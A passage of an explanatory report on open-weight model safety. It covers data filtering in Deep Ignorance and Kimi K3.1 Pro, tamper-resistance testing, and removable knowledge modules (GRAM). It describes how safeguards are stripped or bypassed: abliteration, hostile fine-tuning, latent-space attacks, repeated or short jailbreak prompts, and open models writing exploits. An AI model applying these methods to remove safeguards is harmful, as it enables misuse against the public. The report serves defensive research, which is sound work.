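# Open-weight safety research partnerships: training and monitoring methods published for open models

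## What open weights are, and who can act on a released model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does with an input. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run or alter Ergo without asking Amazon. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the user sends text to the developer's service (or a licensed one) and gets text back, while the weights stay on the company's machines.

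People often call open-weight models "open source", but that is a stronger claim. The Open Source Initiative, the body behind the usual definition, also asks for the data recipe, an account of the training data that would let others build something comparable. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with one. Outsiders can examine such a model's internals but mostly can't see what it was trained on, which makes it harder to trace the source of unwanted behavior.

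Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model learns to predict text across trillions of words and word fragments, and it picks up most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and turns it from a text predictor into an assistant, in Ergo's case one for software engineering. Refusal training, a part of post-training, teaches a model to decline harmful requests. If Ergo declines to write ransomware, refusal training is the likely reason. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples. A bank might fine-tune Ergo on its own code, but someone else might use the same technique to remove the model's refusals.

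### From the developer to the user

People can get Ergo in two ways. Amazon put the weights on Hugging Face, the best-known hub (a site where people download models and share modified versions). Amazon also acts as a host by running Ergo on its cloud service, Bedrock, for customers who pay by the token (a word or piece of a word). The host and the developer are often different companies. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 hosted by Fireworks and of Z.ai's GLM-4.7 hosted by Together. Customers who run a downloaded model on their own hardware are self-hosting. Self-hosting Ergo takes a lot of hardware, but Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some other open models fit on a personal device.

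| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, the training run, its own tests | The model before release; later versions | The release, until it happens; afterwards only its own service |
| Hub | Uploaded files, their descriptions, download counts | Listings and conditions of access | Further downloads from its own site |
| Host | Requests, answers and the model's internal computation, unless its privacy terms forbid this | Filters and monitors around the model; the version on offer | A request or a customer account |
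| Self-hosting user | Everything on their own machine | Everything, weights included | Their own use |

The hub can see many models but little of how they are used. By 1 December 2026 Hugging Face held more than three million public models, and developers had built over 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's autumn survey. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, on the summer edition of the same survey, reports that 1.5% of the model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. A hub could therefore cover nearly all downloads by inspecting only its busiest repositories. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because one copy may sit on a disk while another serves a whole company, and the hub has no record of copies that people pass among themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) also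 note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that sites like Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

A host is much better placed to monitor use, since every request passes through its machines, but it may not do so. Amazon promises Bedrock customers zero data retention for Ergo, so it does not store their prompts or the model's answers, and zero operator access, so its staff cannot access the running system. Enterprise customers want these guarantees, but they rule out the kind of later log review that catches abuse spread over a long period. Software could in principle still score each request as it passes.

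The licence is the developer's only control over people who host a model themselves. Ergo's licence lets them run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, subject to an acceptable use policy, but Amazon has no technical means of knowing whether someone running it on a private server complies with that policy.

### Why release is final

Two OpenAI models show the difference between closed and open weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month according to Casper and colleagues. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have a similar flaw, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but the copies they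 had already downloaded would have kept working as before.

A weights file contains only the model, so it also lacks most of the safeguards around a closed model. In a closed service, a separate program called an input filter reads each request and may block it, and an output filter checks the model's answer. The company can also watch for suspicious patterns across an account and ban it. A developer can publish its filters too, as Alibaba did with Qwen3Guard and IBM with Granite Guardian, and a careful business will install them, but the people they are meant to stop will leave them out.

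Refusal training is stored in the weights, so it is included when someone downloads a model, but it is not very robust. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", a modification that makes a model stop refusing requests, and reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models. Often this modification isn't necessary. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and its July 2026 report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that safeguards barely interfered with its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times.

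A safeguard for an open model has to be built into the weights and keep working after people edit them. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the practical aim is to make undoing it take substantial resources.

### How far behind the open models are

How much this matters depends on what open models can do. At the start of December 2026 the strongest was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long before 3 December a public closed model had first matched each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite of benchmarks built for comparison over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, against 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, and a closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot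 published the weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time that passed between then and 3 December. Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is longer.

Other overall measures agree fairly well. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its capabilities index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had put the gap at three months. 凤凰网 reports that the Hugging Face survey found a gap of two to five months. The "6 to 12 months" that Casper and colleagues quote comes from older work and is out of date.

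An average score can hide large differences between tasks. In the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, while the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score about 71. On a test of scientific work at the command line, Kimi scores 35.7 and Astra scores 67.9. Amazon ran most of these tests itself and had a product to sell, but it had no obvious reason to favor Kimi.

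For misuse, the most cited estimate is AISI's on cyber tasks, which puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The upper end comes from simulated networks. On one of these, "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of what it was doing. AISI also did little to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underrates them slightly.

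More recently, on 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the top open model. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap is widening again, but it is a reason not to treat the narrowing AISI found as a steady trend. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but that it was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

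AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the safeguards. Some of these abilities are already available without them. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet shipped to users into working one-click exploits for about $1,000 each.

### The unsolved problems

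Casper and colleagues list sixteen open technical problems and sort them by stage of a model's life.

Three open problems concern training data. Filtering out dangerous material before pretraining seems to work for whole scientific domains, such as hazardous biology, but to work poorly for diffuse traits, such as toxicity. Nobody knows how far it can work for hacking, where attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. Filters must also handle many languages, images and ever larger models without removing much harmless text. A model might still gain a dangerous ability by combining information from innocuous documents that pass the filter.

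Three more problems concern training methods that try to make a finished model resist modification. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Developers of these methods often report that they withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but when other teams attack them, the best last several hundred steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Some researchers prefer to teach the model false beliefs about dangerous procedures, but this tends to disturb its other knowledge. The remaining problem is retrieval. A model that never learned about biological threats can still answer questions about them if the user pastes in a textbook, and no defence against this yet survives tampering.

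Four of the problems concern testing. There is no common test suite for tampering. Most studies try only fine-tuning, though merging two models, pruning parts away or compressing the weights can also damage a safeguard. Researchers don't know which attacks are redundant, so they can't choose an efficient and sufficient set. No one can yet test thousands of modified models at a time. Casper and colleagues add that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

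The three deployment problems are about staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and gathers evidence at each stage. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own server, but attackers may be able to reconstruct them, and sending data back and forth for every token is slow. Locking a model to particular hardware or releasing it in encrypted form might also work for niche uses. Current encryption schemes handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Ergo has more than ten thousand times as many.

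After release, the problems are about identification. Watermarks in the weights tend to fade when users fine-tune or compress a model. Working out which model descends from which would take millions of pairwise comparisons across a hub like Hugging Face. Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, such as proof that certain data was left out, currently requires far too much computation.

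Casper and colleagues also read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. They found mentions of safety-minded data curation for six families and a tampering test for one, gpt-oss, but no mention of tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance for any. Companies may have taken steps they didn't report, and the survey stops in October 2025, but the documentation provides limited evidence of safeguards.

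### Why the work is divided

No single party has everything needed to solve these problems. Only the developer can filter the training data or change the training run, and Casper and colleagues think that private companies currently have limited incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. Hosts have the user traffic. A few research groups and specialist firms such as Goodfire have most of the skill in reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Goodfire could study DeepSeek's R1 because its weights were public. Government institutes such as AISI have some of the knowledge about what would actually help someone attack a network or make a pathogen. In 2026, there was a policy dispute over whether openness helps safety research more than it helps attackers.

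The first cases below, the Deep Ignorance project and Kimi K3.1 Pro, concern training data. AE Studio and Anthropic worked on putting dangerous knowledge into modules that a developer can remove. The cases of gpt-oss and Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, concern whether safeguards survive modification. Ai2, a non-profit laboratory, and Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to training examples. Base Labs worked with Hugging Face and Goodfire on monitoring a model's internals while a host runs it.

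## Removing dangerous material from training data: Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Data filtering means removing material on dangerous subjects before a model trains on it. It is attractive for open models because refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A model that declines a question about a pathogen usually still has the answer in its weights, and a short round of fine-tuning can bring it out. Jain and colleagues described in 2023 how fine-tuning tends to put a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing capabilities, which a little more fine-tuning removes. If the model never learned the answer, an attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning, which requires suitable texts and enough expertise to choose them.

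*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology. The project was a partnership between AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models for research. O'Brien, at EleutherAI, led the filtering and pretraining, while Casper, at AISI, led the attacks on the finished models. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the processors that EleutherAI used to develop the filters.

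### How the filter works

The team avoided real weapons information and worked with what it calls proxy knowledge, facts that are close to biological weapons work but fairly harmless in themselves. It defined the subject using WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions written by biology experts. One question is about which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The benchmark comes with 24,453 documents on the same subjects, called the Forget set because other researchers use it to try to make models forget what the documents contain.

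The filter has two stages. For the first, the team had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract key terms from the Forget set to make a blocklist. A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents. This search took little compute because it only matched text and ran on ordinary processors.

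The second stage is a classifier that estimates the probability that each document flagged by the blocklist is proxy material. The filter drops documents whose probability is above a set threshold. The team built the classifier by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents to distinguish proxy material from ordinary biology and general text. A school textbook chapter on the immune system might mention enough pathogens for the blocklist to flag it, but the classifier should let it through.

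The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training one model, and the filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. The percentage would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model. The computation required is therefore not a good reason for a large developer to skip filtering.

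### The models with and without filtering

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were general web text. The other 50 billion came in a final stage called annealing, which gave more weight to instructions and specialised material.

| Model | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
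| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Weak filter | 8.42% (blocklist alone) | 4.96% (blocklist, then classifier) |
| Strong filter | 8.42% (blocklist alone) | 9.36% (blocklist alone) |

The filtered models were trained on a little repeated text so that all the models were trained on the same number of tokens. For both filtered models, the team removed every pretraining document that the blocklist flagged, without checking them with the classifier, because it preferred losing harmless documents to missing harmful ones. In the annealing data, the classifier cleared nearly half of what the blocklist had flagged, which gives some idea of how many harmless documents were lost from the pretraining data. Casper and colleagues count the loss of many harmless documents as a weakness of the approach.

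### What the models knew

A model could look knowledgeable on WMDP-Bio without knowing any virology. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should give 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives 46%. They made two stricter versions of the test to deal with this.

The first version keeps the multiple-choice format but drops every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which leaves 868 questions. The second, which the team calls the cloze test, has 1,076 questions. The team scores each answer separately, using the probability the model gives it as a continuation of the question. For an answer of n tokens, the team calculates the perplexity, exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the model's probability for token i given the question and the answer's earlier tokens. The answer with the lowest perplexity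 counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n stops short answers from winning because they are short. The cloze test is harder because the model can't compare the choices and eliminate the odd one out.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on the cloze test. On the multiple-choice test, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model, which could mean that they kept some relevant knowledge or that the stricter version still contains some clues.

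The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the best existing methods for suppressing knowledge in a finished model. Circuit breaking trains small additions to several of the model's layers. The model's activations should stay the same on harmless text, but on text about the forbidden subject they should point at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers can't use them. The team also tried a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model against it. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the cloze test, so the two methods would be about equally effective if nobody could modify the models.

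Filtering had no noticeable effect on general ability, as measured by standard tests of common sense and reading comprehension and by MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on the 53 subjects outside biology, and the team saw no significant harm to high-school and college biology. But the team left out virology and medical genomics because they overlap too much with the material it was trying to remove. Legitimate users would be most likely to notice a loss in those two subjects, so the results don't show whether filtering makes the models less useful to medical researchers.

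### How much fine-tuning the models withstood

In the main experiment, the team attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the Forget set itself, which is about the best material an attacker could have for this test. The attack went through the documents twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The team ran it four times on each model, twice training all of the weights and twice training only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute.

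The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning attack for the whole run, while the defences added after pretraining failed less than a tenth of the way through. O'Brien and colleagues found that their attack used more steps and more unique examples than any in ten earlier papers on models of at least a billion parameters.

The contrast was even clearer when the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text instead of the Forget set, to imitate a company that accidentally weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on its own documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although the text had nothing to do with biological threats, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge the model has already learned and filtering keeps the model from learning it.

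Filtering did worse than circuit breaking with adversarial training in one case, a latent-space attack measured on the multiple-choice test. In this attack, the attacker leaves the weights alone and adds an optimised disturbance to the model's activations. It worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on the multiple-choice test but failed on the cloze test. The team suspects that the disturbance made the models better at exploiting multiple-choice questions in general. This seems likely, because no attack can add virology knowledge to a model that lacks it within 64 rounds of optimisation on 32 questions.

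The 10,000-step attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more. They think getting the training texts is harder. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and those contain only proxy material. A collection on actual weapons would need rarer expertise, and the people who have it may not need a language model. The team adds that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to how much a model learns from it. The attacks also give only a lower limit on the risk, since someone else may find a more effective attack.

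### Dangerous information in the prompt

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information in its prompt. To measure this, the team took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the Forget set and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The team then tested the models with only the questions (closed book) and with the abstracts as well (open book).

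When given the abstracts in an open-book test, the filtered models did well. They had lost the facts but could still read scientific English, which any useful model needs to do. This matters more now that people connect models to search engines and let them collect documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the information, an attacker could search for it without a model, so the model adds little. That argument is reasonable for a single fact in a single abstract. It is less convincing when the model combines dozens of papers or explains them to someone who couldn't follow them, which the open-book test did not cover.

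Circuit breaking often stopped models from answering even when the abstract contained the answer, because it interferes with how they process text on the subject, wherever the text comes from. Combining it with filtering also made the models more resistant to latent-space attacks and to prompts that include worked examples. But every defence failed, including the combination, when the team fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstracts. An attacker with an open model can do both, so circuit breaking protects against supplied text only when the attacker doesn't modify the model.

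The team also tried teaching the models false biology. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the Forget set in two ways, once with subtle errors that a non-expert would miss and once with drastic changes that repeatedly involved high-school cell biology. Mixing these documents into the annealing data slowed the fine-tuning attacks slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biological language, which made it easier to guess, and that rewriting each document separately left the models without a consistent set of false claims to learn. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported success with a similar method, so it may have failed here because of how this team produced the documents.

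### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Deep Ignorance* used small models that were weak even for their size. The team stopped training the models once they passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test and never turned them into assistants. In October 2026, Moonshot applied a form of data filtering for hacking material to a model that people want to use.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score on attempted tasks. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found and removed cyber-related text and vulnerability-research tasks from the mid-training data (used between pretraining and post-training) and the reinforcement-learning environments, but kept the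 general coding material. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot may also have been considering its regulators, since China had proposed a week earlier to restrict exports of AI tools that write malware or find vulnerabilities.

To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without these precautions. When asked to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, the unfiltered version succeeded 90.5% of the time and K3.1 Pro 81.0%. That is a drop of about a tenth in the success rate, or a doubling of the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro still does better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, so the gains from the rest of the training were larger than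 the loss from filtering.

*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on the release of the weights, has a table of results that includes two hacking tests that are not Moonshot's own, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The figure for the unfiltered version is from The Indian Express.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
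| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 100 | 42.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
| K3.1 Pro without filtering | – | – | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | – | – | 85.7 |
| K3.1 Pro as released (open) | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |

K3.1 Pro is behind all three closed models on both outside tests, so Moonshot can fairly say that it did not extend the overall frontier. For misuse, however, the comparison with other open models is more relevant, because an attacker could download those instead. K3.1 Pro beats GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI had ranked as the best open model for hacking only about a week earlier, on all three tests. On the internal test, however, K3.1 Pro is behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and would have been ahead without filtering, so on that one test the precautions kept Moonshot from setting a new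 record for open models.

It is harder to say how much K3.1 Pro improves on Kimi K3. CAISI and AISI tested the older model, and NIST, the American standards institute that includes CAISI, reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench. That is far below the 74.7 in the table, but the two figures come from different testers, and results on such tests depend heavily on the tools and number of attempts allowed. Some of the difference is probably real, since the new model also scored higher on Moonshot's internal test.

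The model's refusals do not add much protection. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, a report for the research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model refused nearly all direct requests for harmful help but that its refusals were easy to bypass. Moonshot is therefore relying mainly on the limits of the model's capabilities to protect against determined users.

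### Why biology may be easier to filter than hacking

The two cases differ in both subject and filtering stage, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of subject. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology documents before pretraining began, while K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, which was already pretrained. If Moonshot's filtering covered only mid-training and reinforcement learning, the model still has whatever K3 learned about hacking from the open web. Some of the 81% could be due to that earlier learning rather than to anything special about hacking. A fair test would require pretraining two capable coding models from scratch, one without cyber material, which would be very expensive.

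There are still good reasons to expect hacking skills to be harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works on knowledge that is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, discarding about one document in twelve removed most of the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. A model that was never trained on a particular fact about a virus can only guess it. Finding a flaw in a program depends more on reading code carefully and testing ideas, which ordinary programming tasks also teach. A model that can work out why a program crashes, for example, has some of the skills needed to crash it deliberately. Moonshot AI wanted to keep those skills in K3.1 Pro and succeeded. It reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

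Filtering works worst on general tendencies. In 2025, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, and both groups suggested that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering did not reliably protect them against fine-tuning. They conclude that a model doesn't need specific knowledge to be rude or compliant, so there is no specific set of documents to remove. Hacking seems to fall in between, because understanding a certain class of memory error takes precise knowledge, but patience in hunting for one is closer to a general skill.

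The weakness to information in the prompt probably also matters more for hacking than for biology. Much of what an attacker needs is specific to the target, such as its source code or the text of a recent security fix, and would go into the prompt anyway. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits from fixes that were already public. The model can then test its attempt and try again if it fails, while the equivalent step in biology takes a laboratory and weeks of work.

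Hacking knowledge is probably easier to put back, too. In biology, the best argument that 10,000 steps is a real obstacle was the cost of expert texts. For hacking, an attacker can generate practice tasks and score them automatically, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. Such material is common enough that, according to The News International, it got into Moonshot's training data unintentionally.

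Finally, removing hacking skills harms honest users more than removing dangerous knowledge of biology, because many more people need a model that can find holes in their own software than one that knows how to make a virus more transmissible. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their systems, including old ones that get little attention. A more thorough filter would therefore also take more away from defenders. AE Studio and Anthropic have tried a possible solution, which is to train the knowledge into a separate module that a developer can remove before release.

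### What outsiders can check

O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering and testing code and all their models, including versions that combine filtering with circuit breaking. Anyone with a few processors can repeat the attacks or try new ones. The team withheld its filtered pretraining dataset as a precaution, presumably because comparing it with the original text would show which documents the filter had removed. The published code also lets others repeat the pretraining, but that takes far more computing power than repeating the attacks.

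Other work from 2025 partly supports the result. O'Brien and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, on filtered data. The resulting models had up to 500 million parameters and also resisted fine-tuning, though the attacks lasted at most 500 steps. In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. They also cite findings that filtering did not work well for narrower scientific topics and that one form of it, tested by OpenAI, was ineffective for gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it. O'Brien and Casper are the review's first two authors, so it isn't an independent judgement of their own method.

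Outsiders can check much less of Moonshot's claim. The weights of K3.1 Pro are on Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), but Moonshot's account of the filtering is one section of a post that *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls a launch post rather than a technical report. The test behind the 81.0% and 90.5% scores is internal, and Moonshot built the unfiltered version only for comparison, so nobody else can reproduce the difference between the two scores. The Indian Express noted in October that no one had independently verified the results.

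Moonshot's two figures also describe the models as the company trained them, and don't measure how much hacking skill K3.1 Pro would regain if it were fine-tuned on the kind of material Moonshot removed. *Deep Ignorance* centres on that measurement, and it would be the most useful one to have here. Others have been able to attempt it since the weights were released, but it is expensive because K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. IT之家 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes in their standard format, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Even the compressed version is far too large for a consumer graphics card, so for now the model's size probably stops more casual attackers than the filtering does.

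## Putting dangerous knowledge in removable modules: AE Studio and Anthropic

Data filtering produces one model with one set of abilities. With filtering alone, a developer that wanted a full version for vetted biosecurity laboratories and a safer one for the public would have to pretrain two models, one on all the text and one on the filtered text. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used filtering to cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by a third relative to chance, but a vetted researcher using that model would have the same gaps in knowledge as everyone else.

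In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) proposed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for training a single model that keeps its dangerous knowledge in separate modules, which the developer can delete. Most of the team works at AE Studio, which builds software for clients and researches AI alignment. Two members are at Anthropic, which also provided computing power for the larger experiments.

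### Gradient routing before GRAM

As a model learns to predict text, the training program calculates a gradient for each weight, a number that shows how much a small change to that weight would raise or lower the error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Training on a paper about viruses therefore changes weights throughout the model, and those changes are very hard to find and undo later.

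*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. A mask value of 1 lets an update through and 0 blocks it. The model still uses all its weights to make predictions, but training updates only the chosen region. In one test, the team routed the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's activations. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" ended up there too, without being routed. The team calls this absorption. Once a region has become useful for a subject, the model relies on it for related text, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

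They also routed 20 virology terms to a small region of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the region damaged the model's performance on ordinary text so badly that they had to repair it with a short round of fine-tuning. After they retrained the model on two documents from the Forget set used in *Deep Ignorance*, its loss (the average prediction error) stayed 0.182 above the original level on that material and only 0.032 above it on general text. The knowledge was therefore mostly in the intended region, but deleting that region did too much damage to be practical.

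Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter. They blocked text labelled as biology from updating any weights outside the removable part, and switched that part off for some of the other text so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. This reduced computing efficiency by about 5% for a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia.

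### How GRAM trains and deletes a module

GRAM has a module for each dangerous subject. The team adds a small group of neurons per subject to every feed-forward layer, the part of a language model that seems to store much of its factual knowledge. In the main experiment, each group is a tenth as wide as the ordinary layer. The layer's output for an input x is

core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + … + mₖ·moduleₖ(x),

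where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

Before training, the developer sorts the text into general material and k dangerous categories. Each training batch (the group of texts behind one update) comes from only one of these. Let θ be the shared weights, which include everything outside the modules, and let φᵢ be the weights of module i. For a batch from category i with loss L and learning rate η, the update in simplified form is

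φᵢ ← φᵢ − η ∂L/∂φᵢ
θ ← θ − b η ∂L/∂θ, where b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

The other modules stay as they were. Dangerous text never changes the shared weights if p is 0, and always does if p is 1. The table gives the settings for the main experiment, except for unlabelled text, which the team tried only in a separate experiment.

| Text in the batch | Parts used for the prediction | Parts that learn |
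|---|---|---|
| General | Core, plus one random module in a fifth of batches | All the parts in use |
| Labelled virology | Core and virology module | The virology module always, the shared weights half the time |
| Unlabelled | Core and all modules | All of them |

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, says the shared weights are frozen whenever the model learns from virology text. In the paper itself, those weights are still updated on 30% to 50% of virology batches, depending on the experiment. The team allows this because the modules work better when the shared weights contain some knowledge of the subject.

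The team also occasionally switched on a random module while training on general text. Without this step, the core worked well alone but noticeably worse with a module attached, because the modules had never been trained on general text. When the team switched one on for every general batch, the core came to depend on the modules and got worse without them.

To remove a subject while serving the model, the developer sets its m to 0. This would not be enough for an open release, because a user could set m back to 1, so the developer has to delete φᵢ from the file before publishing it.

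### Sixteen versions from one run

Each module can be on or off, so one training run with k categories can give up to 2ᵏ versions, or sixteen with four categories. A developer could publish the version with no modules and offer a version with only the virology module to a vaccine laboratory. Filtering would take sixteen training runs to produce the same set. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) lists fifteen kinds of knowledge that a developer might want to control, which would require 32,768 filtering runs.

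The method works only if the subjects are separable. If a model needs the same knowledge for ordinary biology and for making a pathogen, no arrangement of modules can keep the first ability and delete the second. The labels must also cover most of the dangerous text, the shared weights must not learn too much from it, and the modules must work in combinations that did not occur in training.

Roland and colleagues tested the last condition only in part. They tried six of the sixteen versions: the core alone, the core with each single module, and the core with all four. With all four modules on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone. That is encouraging because training never activated all four together in this experiment, but nobody has reported results for pairs or triples of modules.

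Having many versions of a model is less useful when the models are open. All the versions share the same core, so if a developer published one with the virology module and another with the cybersecurity module, anyone could copy both modules into one model. The developer therefore has to choose which modules to leave out of every public version, and can reserve other combinations only for customers of its own service.

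### Comparison with filtering

The team measured performance with a compute ratio. They trained an ordinary model on all the text and recorded its loss throughout training. If another model's final loss equals the ordinary model's loss halfway through training, its ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally good. The team wanted a high ratio on general text and permitted subjects and a low ratio on removed subjects.

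The first experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and two million synthetic children's stories, with four of the 48 topics standing in for dangerous subjects. In one prompt, a boy wakes to a strange whirring noise outside his home. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The table gives average ratios over three training runs. The last column was measured after a short attempt to retrain the model on the removed topics.

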